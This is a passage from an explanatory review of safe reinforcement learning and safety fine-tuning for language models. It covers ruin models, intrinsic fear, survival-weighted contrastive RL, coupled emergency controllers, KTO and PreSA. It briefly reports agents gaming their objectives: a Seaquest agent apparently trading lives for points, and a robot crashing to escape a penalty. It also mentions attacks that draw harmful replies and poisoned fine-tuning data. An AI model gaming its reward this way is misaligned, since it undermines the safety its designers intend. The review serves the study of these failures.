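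This is the strongest case for keeping expected reward as the objective. The robot needs no reference point, it doesn't avoid harmless variation in its reward, and ordinary battery use doesn't stop it from setting out. It also becomes more cautious when it has more to lose.

But that caution depends on how much future reward the robot stands to lose. With a discount factor below about 0.9, it takes the stairs again. If it has a fixed number of deliveries to make and no discounting, it takes the stairs on the last nine, when the remaining reward is too small to justify avoiding the risk. The robot in the crowd had the same weakness, since it lost almost no reward by colliding near the goal. The argument also applies only to failures that stop the agent. A robot that knocks someone over and drives on loses no future reward unless the designer ends the episode or adds a penalty.

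### Playing safe near ruin

Chen works out the argument in a preprint, using a model with a single number S, such as a company's cash. The company is ruined when S reaches zero or less, and ruin is permanent. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes S by a fixed amount s, and a risky one, which adds w with probability p and otherwise subtracts ℓ. The reward is the change in S. With discount factor γ, the Bellman equation is

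V(S) = the larger of

- safe: s + γV(S + s)
- risky: p[w + γV(S + w)] + (1 − p)[−ℓ + γV(S − ℓ)]

and V(S) equals a fixed number, the value of ruin, whenever S is zero or less. The agent has no curved utility, no extra weight on losses and no distorted probabilities.

Chen's two main examples both use γ = 0.95:

| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 with probability 0.65, otherwise −30 | +30 with probability 0.40, otherwise −50 |
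| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Value of ruin | −100 | −100,000 |
| Best policy near ruin | safe in the nearest 30 states | risky in the nearest 16 states |

In the growth example, the risky action earns five times as much on average as the safe one. Far from ruin, the agent always takes the risky action, and the value of doing so approaches 5.1 / 0.05 = 102. At S = 30 or below, one loss means ruin. Solving the equation at S = 30 gives a value of about 59 for the safe action and 17 for the risky one. The agent therefore takes the safe action in all 30 states nearest ruin, collecting 1 point at a time until a single loss can no longer ruin it.

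The bend in the value function partly resembles the prospect-theory curve. Moving from S = 1 to S = 2 adds about 0.5 to the agent's value, while moving from 30 to 31 adds about 2, because each safe step brings the profitable gambles closer. Beyond that point, each further step away from ruin adds gradually less. But in prospect theory people take risks where the curve gets steeper, whereas Chen's agent is cautious there because a loss would ruin it.

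Much of this caution comes from the value of −100 for ruin, which the designer chooses. If ruin had a value of zero and only ended all reward, the agent would still play safe at S = 30, but at S = 1 it would do better to gamble at once than to spend 30 steps earning 1 point each. Chen concludes that cautious behaviour can emerge without being hand-coded into the agent's preferences. The preferences do not encode caution, but the designer still has to decide how bad ruin is, much as when choosing a penalty for a fall.

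### Where the 2.23 comes from

Chen measures the agent's loss sensitivity by comparing how far its value falls after a loss with how far it rises after a win:

λ*(S) = [V(S) − V(S − ℓ)] / [V(S + w) − V(S)]

In the growth example, this ratio peaks near the edge of the safe zone and approaches a limit of about 2.23 far from ruin. Chen derives a formula for this limit from the shortfall u(S) = 102 − V(S), the amount by which the risk of ruin lowers the agent's value.

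Far from ruin the agent always takes the risky action, so V(S) equals the average reward of 5.1 plus the discounted average of the next values. The number 102 satisfies the same equation. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward and leaves

u(S) = γ[p·u(S + w) + (1 − p)·u(S − ℓ)]

Suppose that the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor ρ with each unit of distance from ruin, so that u(S) = Cρ^S. Dividing both sides by Cρ^S gives

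1 = γ[pρ^w + (1 − p)ρ^(−ℓ)]

Let z = ρ^w, the fraction of the shortfall that remains after one win, and let r = ℓ/w, the size of a loss relative to a win. The equation becomes

γ[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1

It has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. The left side is a convex function of ρ that grows without limit as ρ approaches zero and equals γ, which is less than 1, when ρ = 1. Chen uses a standard result on equations of this kind to show that this solution determines the shortfall far from ruin. Putting it into the definition of λ* gives

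limit of λ* = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

In the growth example, r = 30/24 = 1.25 and z ≈ 0.600, so one win removes about 40% of the shortfall. One loss increases it by about 89%, which is about 2.23 times the size of the change from a win (0.893 / 0.400). Chen compared the formula with 343 numerical solutions and found a median error of 0.14%.

The asymmetry depends mainly on the probability of winning. The limit is 1.55 at p = 0.55 and 4.34 at p = 0.80. Most of the asymmetry remains when losses and wins are the same size, with a limit of 2.14 if the other settings don't change. The figure of 2.23 is therefore close to the standard human estimate of 2.25 because of the settings, and Chen does not claim to explain human behaviour.

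The ratio also doesn't show how cautious the agent is. From S = 31 upwards, the agent takes every gamble, although its loss sensitivity stays above 2. By S = 271, a loss lowers its value by about 0.25 and a win raises it by about 0.11, which is too little to affect the choice when the immediate rewards are −30 and +24. Chen's agent becomes cautious only where a loss could ruin it, whereas an agent with λ = 2.25 built into its rewards would weigh losses more heavily everywhere.

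### Gambling when decline is certain

In the decline example, both actions lose money on average, but the safe one loses less. The agent takes the safe action in most states but gambles in the 16 states nearest ruin. In all 69 decline settings Chen tested, the agent gambled in the states closest to ruin.

The case of S = 16 shows why. The safe action subtracts 16 and leads to certain ruin, for a value of −16 − 0.95 × 100,000 = −95,016. The gamble also leads to ruin 60% of the time, but otherwise it puts the agent at 46, several steps from ruin, so its value is about −86,800. Ruin will come eventually under any policy, but discounting reduces its penalty by 5% for each step of delay.

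Here the gamble is the only way to survive the next step. The curved loss side of prospect theory produces a different kind of gambling, which can favour an option with both a worse average and a worse worst case. The risk-taking agent is safer here if safety is judged by how long it postpones failure. But ruin has the same value in the model however far S falls below zero, so the agent would have little reason to avoid a larger final loss, which in a real company could fall on creditors or customers.

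The result also depends on ruin being far worse than continuing to decline. If ruin were worth −100, as in the growth example, instead of −100,000, the agent at S = 16 would choose the safe action (worth −111) over the gamble (about −125) and be ruined at once. Staying in business forever would bring discounted losses of about 320, so ruin at −100 is the smaller loss. The agent that crashed to escape its waiting penalty behaved the same way. Making failure permanent therefore leads to caution only if the agent's future is worth more than the failure.

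Chen also trained a tabular Q-learning agent that didn't know the transition probabilities. Its values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in growth and 1.00 in decline. Random noise of up to half the size of a loss changed the limiting loss sensitivity by less than 10%. But the agent had an easy task, because it started from random states, some of them close to ruin, acted at random half the time and trained for 500,000 episodes. This training was also dangerous, since nearly every episode in decline would have ended in ruin.

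The model has one dimension, two actions and a single boundary at a known place, whereas a robot has to discover its boundary from camera images, usually by crossing it. Chen leaves deep reinforcement learning to future work.

### Networks that forget the cliff

A deep agent may fail to learn this careful policy even when failure ends its reward. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) offers an early explanation. It studies the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning that learns from a buffer of stored experience.

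When a DQN learns to avoid a disaster, it stops collecting examples of it. The old examples eventually drop out of the replay buffer, while the network keeps adjusting its values to fit ordinary experience. Its estimates for the dangerous states can then drift upwards until the agent returns to them. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it has no effect once the disaster examples are gone. A larger λ should fail for the same reason, since it can't magnify a loss that is missing from the training data.

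Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simple game, Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and earns more reward the higher it is. Each move shifts the player 0.01 up or down, plus random noise of about the same size. If it goes past either end, it falls and the episode ends. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and then turn back. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it started always moving up and went over the edge.

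Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to predict the probability F that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states that preceded it into a danger buffer that it never empties. The second network always trains on half dangerous and half safe states, so it doesn't forget. The Q-network then learns from its usual target minus

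λ × F(next state)

where λ is a "fear factor", unrelated to loss aversion. In Adventure Seeker, the researchers set it to 40 and marked the last five states before each fall as dangerous. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, five steps of warning weren't enough, because by then the pole could no longer be saved. Some runs lasted for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. With 20 steps of warning, the agents did much better than ordinary DQNs. Replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model brought no improvement over the DQN.

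The Atari results were mixed on safety. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe.

| Game | Reward compared with DQN | Catastrophes compared with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | higher | about the same |
| Asteroids | higher | fewer |
| Freeway | rapid improvement from zero | the paper stresses reward |

A penalty for approaching danger may help an agent play better without making it fail less often, as happened in Seaquest. The researchers suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that trades lives for points.

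Intrinsic fear also changes the objective, so the agent no longer maximises exactly the original expected reward. Lipton and colleagues proved that with a perfect fear model and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. If ε is 1% and λ is 40, the bound allows a loss of 0.4 per step out of a maximum of 1. The method therefore suits tasks in which a good policy stays well away from danger, and is less suitable for a building whose only corridor passes the stairs.

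These experiments are ten years old and used small networks and one family of algorithms. But the problem is more general, because any network that trains mostly on recent experience will see few examples of a disaster it has learned to avoid.

### Learning from one bit of failure

Some newer agents learn without a designed reward, so a penalty has nothing to modify. In contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), the agent receives a goal, such as a position to reach, and learns from where its past actions led. For each past action, the algorithm picks a state that the agent reached later and treats it as a goal that the action helped to reach. A critic network learns to distinguish these goals from goals reached in other episodes, and the agent uses the critic's score to judge which action makes a given goal more likely.

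*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in CRL when failure ends the episode. CRL picks goals only from the states before the failure and gives every trajectory the same total weight. A robot that reaches its goal and falls ten steps later can therefore look as successful as one that reaches it and stays upright.

The missing quantity is what Li and colleagues call survival mass. Imagine picking a future moment at random, with nearer moments more likely according to the discount factor γ. The survival mass Z is the probability that the agent hasn't failed by then. For a trajectory with L steps before failure,

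Z = 1 − γ^L

With γ = 0.99, a trajectory that ends after ten steps has a Z of about 0.10, and one that lasts 500 steps has a Z of 0.99. Ordinary CRL weights both equally, which exaggerates the value of the shorter one about tenfold.

Li and colleagues' method, Safe-CRL, makes two corrections. It multiplies each example's contribution to the critic's training loss by Z, and it adds log Z to the score the agent uses to choose actions. The second correction follows from the definition of expected value. The discounted chance of being at the goal equals Z, the chance of still being active, multiplied by the chance of being at the goal if still active. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A small extra network learns Z from a single bit, which records whether the agent had failed by the sampled moment.

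Safe-CRL therefore contains no loss aversion. It corrects an estimate of expected reward that omitted failure. Li and colleagues considered adding failure as an explicit outcome, but failure would have needed special handling in the critic's training, and no one would ask the agent to reach it as a goal.

The researchers compared Safe-CRL with Scaling-CRL, which it builds on, in 12 simulated tasks. The Point and Car robots had to avoid obstacles. The four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid had to stay upright on a slippery floor and, in the Pitfall tasks, keep out of hazard areas. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers trained each method with five random seeds. The table lists Scaling-CRL's result first and Safe-CRL's second. Goal coverage is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at least once.

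| Task | Survival (steps) | Time at goal (steps) | Goal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 555 → 632 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 82% → 83% |
| Car Goal | 465 → 550 | 2.2 → 2.4 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant Goal | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant H-Maze | 587 → 796 | 391 → 413 | 58% → 54% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 426 → 785 | 216 → 314 | 56% → 46% |
| Ant Big Maze | 300 → 768 | 122 → 371 | 62% → 52% |
| Ant Big Pitfall | 295 → 821 | 117 → 452 | 73% → 63% |
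| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 491 → 847 | 109 → 348 | 42% → 51% |
| Humanoid Goal | 146 → 386 | 22 → 266 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 130 → 374 | 0.6 → 200 | 6% → 32% |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 121 → 638 | 14 → 493 | 54% → 68% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 31% → 67% |

(In Point Goal and Car Goal, the goal moves as soon as the robot reaches it, so time at goal stays short.)

Survival and time at goal rose in every task, often by a large factor. Goal coverage fell in five tasks, all with the Ant. In Ant Big Maze, the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal was ten percentage points lower for the safer robot, but it stayed there about three times as long on average. This trade-off suits a robot that has to hold a position better than one that only has to deliver a parcel.

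Survival time also doesn't measure how often the robot fails. The Humanoid Goal robot lasted 386 steps on average, so it completed the full 1,000 steps in at most 39% of episodes and fell in the rest. Li and colleagues also set no limit on accidents during training.

Most of the improvement in survival came from the log Z term, which corrects the agent's score. In a separate test on Humanoid Goal with smaller networks, survival was 114 steps for Scaling-CRL, 146 with the critic's correction alone, 397 with the log Z term alone and 413 with both. The researchers also multiplied log Z by 0.2 and by 5. A larger multiplier generally increased survival, but its effect on reaching goals varied between tasks. So extra weight on failure could still improve safety after the expected value had been corrected, but it sometimes reduced performance.

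The experiments don't show whether Safe-CRL is safer than a loss-averse or constrained agent, because they include neither. The main baseline had a known error in how it treated failure, and Safe-CRL's large gains over it show how much that error mattered.

### A separate controller for emergencies

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, give safety and performance to two controllers that act together. The regular controller minimises the average cost of the task. The emergency controller tries to keep the system out of unsafe states for as long as possible. It maximises

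the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × log(probability of staying safe for n steps)

For example, if the probability of surviving is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, the agent has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. The best possible factor is 1, which means the agent never fails. The emergency controller prepares for the worst action the regular controller might take, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions.

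The emergency controller's learning rule represents failure as a multiplication by zero. After a safe step, the rule moves the estimate for the action towards the value of the next state, divided by a reference value that keeps the numbers in scale. After an unsafe step, it moves the estimate towards zero, so there is no penalty size to choose.

The regular controller plans as though the system will stay safe indefinitely. It replaces the true probability of each next state with

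p(next | current) × e(next) / (Λ × e(current))

where e measures a state's long-term chance of survival and Λ is the survival factor per step. If two next states are equally likely but one has twice the survival value of the other, their probabilities become two thirds and one third. Unsafe states get a probability of zero. This keeps the task's cost separate from safety, but it also means that the regular controller ignores the danger that remains if the emergency controller fails.

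The guarantee of safety needs several assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite, and the agent can recognise a safe state when it is in one.
- Every safe state is reachable from every other under any pair of policies, without a fixed cycle.
- Every action in a safe state has some chance of leading to another safe state.
- The agent keeps trying every combination of actions in every safe state.
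- Some emergency policy can keep the system safe with certainty, whatever the regular controller does.

The proofs also assume that certain estimates stay within bounds. Under these conditions, the algorithm converges to a policy that never enters an unsafe state. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration during training or a policy that has had only limited training.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with three unsafe cells and on a simplified version of Safety Gymnasium's CarGoal task, which has 169 safe states and one unsafe state. They trained each method with 100 random seeds. With exploration switched off, their agents had a violation probability of exactly zero over 60 decisions and reached the goal with substantial probability. Two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO, had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

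These zeros are due in large part to the available actions. In both tasks, the emergency controller could choose a mode called Shield, which blocks any move into an unsafe state. On the grid, Shield's only drawback was slightly less reliable movement, with a 60% chance of going in the intended direction instead of 70%. The agent had to learn when to use Shield, and the two earlier methods had the same option but used it less well. But an engineer who can build a perfect shield has already solved most of the safety problem and could leave it on all the time.

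The CarGoal task also breaks the assumption that every safe state is reachable from every other, so the proof doesn't explain the result there. Both tests used tables. A neural network that had to recognise safe states from camera images could make mistakes that a table avoids, including forgetting.

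## Learning safe behaviour from labels of good and bad

The methods described so far learn from rewards, costs or failures that the environment produces. A language model that answers questions has no such environment, so developers often train it on people's judgements of its replies. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) brought prospect theory into this kind of training. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only prompts and replies, with each reply labelled desirable or undesirable.

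### The KTO loss

KTO starts with a partly trained language model, the reference model π_ref, and adjusts a copy of it, π_θ. The implied reward of a reply y to a prompt x is

r = log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The value r is zero when both models are equally likely to give the reply, and positive when training has made the reply more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the new model's own replies. This average is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. Generating replies to calculate it would be slow, so the algorithm pairs each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative.

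The value of an example is

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable reply

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable reply

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues used σ because the exponent in the original prospect-theory formula made training numerically unstable. The setting β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on the two labels. The training loss is the average of λ − v over the dataset, where λ is the weight for each example's label.

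Suppose a model answers a certain request with a harmful reply 20% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time. At the start of training, r and z₀ are both zero. With β = 0.1 and λ_U = 1, the loss on a harmful reply labelled undesirable has a slope of 1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 with respect to r, where 0.25 is the slope of σ at zero. Since r changes 0.8 times as fast as the log-odds of the harmful reply, the slope with respect to the log-odds is 0.02. One update with a learning rate of 10 (large, to make the change visible) lowers the log-odds by 0.2 and the probability of the harmful reply to 17.0%. With λ_U = 2.25, the same update lowers the probability to 13.7%.

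The curve's flat ends can weaken this correction where it matters most. Suppose a harmful reply is 500 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and training on other examples has made each token 10.5% more likely. Its r is then about 50. If z₀ is still near zero, the push against the reply is less than 3% of its initial strength, and setting λ_U to 2.25 raises that only to 6%. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a benefit because an example the model fits this badly may be mislabelled, but they also warn that the model may ignore difficult examples it needs to learn from.

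KTO belongs to a family called human-aware losses. These losses compare an output's implied reward with a reference point and pass the difference through a value function that never decreases as the difference grows. The family also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of replies where people preferred one. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But GPT-4 judged the replies on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so the result doesn't show whether harmful replies became rarer.

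### Weights that mostly balance the data

Standard KTO isn't loss-averse, because its weights λ_D and λ_U both equal 1 by default. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes loss aversion to KTO's S-shaped curve, but that curve is symmetric, and Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call equal weights "loss-neutral".

They recommend choosing the weights so that

λ_D × (number of desirable examples) / [ λ_U × (number of undesirable examples) ]

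lies between 1 and 1.5. With 990 good examples, 10 bad ones and λ_D = 1, λ_U would be between 66 and 99. This looks like extreme loss aversion, but it gives the bad examples no more total influence than the good ones. *SLIME* (2026) likewise describes the weights as a way to handle unbalanced data.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that more total weight on undesirable examples may work better for preventing toxic output. The results they report for different weights, however, measure ability. They trained a model with equal numbers of good and bad examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

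| Weight of a bad example relative to a good one | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Doubling the relative weight of bad examples, a factor close to the human λ of 2.25, lowered the BBH score by 22 points. A developer might accept that drop for a large reduction in harm, but the table doesn't show whether there was one.

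### Unequal labels and unequal returns

KTO learns offline from a fixed set of labelled examples, so the model takes no risks and faces no consequences during training. Its unequal weights, λ_D and λ_U, apply to labels, whereas those in earlier sections apply to rewards, prediction errors or returns. Ethayarajh and colleagues also leave out probability weighting, because people never see the full range of replies a model might give. Lepel and Barakat do apply CPT to a full distribution, that of an agent's total returns, but their method needs rewards from the environment, and they leave learning from human feedback to future work.

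The delivery robot shows the difference. Suppose its dataset contains 100 trips on each route, with one fall on the stairs, and every trip without a fall is labelled desirable. The robot initially chooses each route half the time. In the first KTO update, 99 good trips push it towards the stairs, 100 good trips push it towards the long route, and the fall pushes it away from the stairs. The net push is away from the stairs for any positive weights, and λ_U changes only how strong that push is.

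The 2 extra points for a quick trip and the size of the loss have no influence here. The labels would be the same if the fall had only scratched the robot's paint. An agent that multiplies negative returns by λ does weigh these amounts. If people give scores instead of two labels, a designer can put more weight on extreme examples, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest. Even then, the weights apply to the recorded examples, not to the spread of outcomes the new policy will produce.

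### Separate labels for reward and safety

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts KTO's loss to robots and vehicles. Its method, PreSA, learns from short segments of recorded behaviour. Each pair of segments has a label for which one did the task better, and each segment is also labelled safe or unsafe.

PreSA first trains a reference policy to imitate all the segments. It then scores a segment by adding up, over its steps,

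γ^t × β × log [ π_θ(action | state) / π_ref(action | state) ]

and subtracts the average score of all segments, which serves as the reference point. If the result is u, the policy's probability of classifying the segment correctly is p = σ(u) for a safe segment and σ(−u) for an unsafe one. The policy should prefer the better segment in each pair while keeping the average p at or above a threshold δ. In training, it minimises

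preference loss + ν × the average of [ w × (δ − p) ]

The preference loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy ranks a pair correctly. The penalty ν adjusts during training. The weight w is λ_s for safe segments and λ_u for unsafe ones. With δ = 0.95, an unsafe segment with u = −1 has p = 0.73, so the policy has to make that behaviour less likely.

Unlike the cost constraints used in Safety Gym, this constraint limits how badly the policy classifies old segments, not how much cost it will incur. Gong and colleagues prove that the average p on a large dataset is close to the average on new segments, and present this as assurance that the policy will stay safe in use. But the proof assumes that the new segments come from the same source as the old ones, whereas a trained policy chooses its own actions and may reach states that the dataset barely covers.

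### Where PreSA met the cost limit

Gong and colleagues tested PreSA on 38 simulated tasks: 21 from Safety Gym, 8 from BulletGym (which has similar robots and shorter episodes), and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive. They used the simulators' true rewards and costs to label 10,000 pairs of segments. They used three cost limits and three random seeds per task, and scaled the results so that a cost above 1 breaks the limit.

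Three baselines used the same kinds of feedback. Binary Alignment, the closest to KTO, uses a single label that is good only if a segment is both safe and preferred. BC-Safe-Seg imitates the safe segments. Safe-RLHF learns models of reward and cost, then trains a policy under a cost limit. Two of the other baselines, BC-Safe and CDT, had the true rewards and costs. BC-Safe imitates safe trajectories, and CDT is a sequence model that takes the cost limit into account. The last three columns give average reward, then average cost.

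| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety Gym | BulletGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSA | 31 | 0.25, 1.23 | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.51 |
| Binary Alignment | 28 | 0.03, 1.22 | 0.23, 1.27 | 0.00, 0.09 |
| BC-Safe-Seg | 21 | 0.38, 1.34 | 0.53, 2.11 | 0.10, 0.17 |
| Safe-RLHF | 12 | 0.32, 1.70 | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.37, 1.25 |
| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

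PreSA met the limit in more tasks than the other methods that learned from feedback. Binary Alignment met it in nearly as many tasks but earned very little reward, so separate labels for reward and safety helped. BC-Safe, which only copies safe behaviour, met the limit in as many tasks as PreSA and earned more reward in two of the three groups, but it needed the true costs to pick its examples.

PreSA broke the limit in seven tasks, sometimes by a wide margin:

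| Task | PreSA's cost |
|---|---|
| HopperVelocity | 5.89 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 4.11 |
| AntCircle | 3.78 |
| CarCircle1 | 2.86 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 1.96 |
| CarButton1 | 1.87 |
| CarButton2 | 1.27 |

In the first two tasks, robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. BC-Safe-Seg had costs of only 0.64 and 0.54 and earned more reward than PreSA, so copying the safe segments worked better here than PreSA's more elaborate loss.

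Gong and colleagues also collected labels from people for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Evaluators who didn't know which method had produced each trip judged 87% of PreSA's trips safe at the intersection and 83% on the U-turn. For a policy trained on people's overall preferences, which mixed task performance with safety, the figures were 80% and 73%. The test used only 10 trips per method for each of three seeds, so each gap is only a few trips.

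### Changing the weight and keeping the labels

One of Gong and colleagues' experiments separates the effect of unequal weights from that of the safety labels. They kept the labels and changed η, the total weight of the safe segments divided by that of the unsafe ones. These are the averages for the eight BulletGym tasks:

| η | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 7 |
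| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.65 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.42 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.83 | 4 |

Putting more weight on unsafe segments reduced the average cost, and moving from equal weights to η = 0.1 also increased the reward. This is direct evidence that unequal weights on labels can make a policy safer. However, the effect varied between tasks. In CarCircle, the cost was 0.91 at η = 0.1 and 0.42 at η = 1. In AntCircle, both the cost and the reward fell to zero at η = 5.

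The comparison also favours η = 0.1, because Gong and colleagues kept the other settings at the values they had chosen for it. Some of those settings matter about as much as η. For example, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.85 raised the average cost from 0.81 to 1.68. For Safety Gym they chose η = 2, which gives safe segments twice the total weight of unsafe ones, so extra weight on unsafe segments isn't a general rule even within this study.

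η also differs from the loss-aversion coefficient, which compares single outcomes. In the BallCircle task with the strictest limit, 3,374 segments were safe and 16,626 unsafe, so at η = 0.1 each unsafe segment counted about twice as much as a safe one. In DroneRun with the loosest limit, where most segments were safe, it counted 19 times as much.

Removing the weights in four tasks raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72. Removing the reference point in all eight BulletGym tasks raised the average cost from 0.81 to 1.93, though it also raised the average reward from 0.41 to 0.53. The labels also have to be reliable. PreSA met the limit in all four tasks tested when Gong and colleagues reversed 10% of the safety labels, but exceeded it in two of them when they reversed 30%.

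### Harmful output from language models

The suggestion that a larger λ_U would reduce toxic output is plausible, but a search of papers published since January 2025 found no experiment that tested it by changing only KTO's label weights and measuring how often a language model gave harmful replies.

The closest evidence comes from *OPIUM* (2026), which varies the weight of a separate safety term while adjusting a model's internal representations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger weight reduced the share of attacks that drew a harmful reply, though each further increase helped less. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that share rose slightly in some settings. Both models stayed about as useful as before. *OPIUM* did not vary the weights on labelled examples.

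Other researchers have had problems training with KTO on safety data. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) compares KTO with DPO and ordinary fine-tuning for making models safer in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. It reports unstable rewards and gradients with KTO. The researchers suspected that the reference point was the cause and changed that part of the formula. *GuardPaint* (2026), on image generation, describes a version of KTO with weights of 1 for safe images, 5 for nudity and 12 for violence. The project later replaced KTO with another method because of training failures.

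A penalty on unsafe replies has a more predictable effect than a weight on labels. *BSO* (2026) starts from an objective that subtracts a penalty C from the helpfulness reward of every unsafe reply and penalises distance from the reference model with strength β. The best policy for that objective takes the reference model's odds of giving an unsafe reply rather than an equally helpful safe one and multiplies them by e^(−C/β). If the reference model gives the unsafe reply 20% of the time, setting C to 3β reduces this to 1.2%. As C grows, the probability approaches zero. Like the larger penalty for a fall, this penalty works through expected reward and gives no extra weight to prompts on which the model is especially dangerous.

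*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) deals with those prompts directly by limiting the upper tail of harm across prompts. Suppose two models each give harmful replies 2% of the time, one equally often on every prompt and the other 10% of the time on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest. The 90th percentile of harm per prompt is 2% for the first and 10% for the second. In tests where half the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest average and upper-percentile harm across three models and three tasks. Average harm stayed about as low as before fine-tuning. The method is much closer to the CVaR limits on robots' safety costs than to KTO, because it constrains how harm is distributed in the model's behaviour rather than changing how much each label counts in training.
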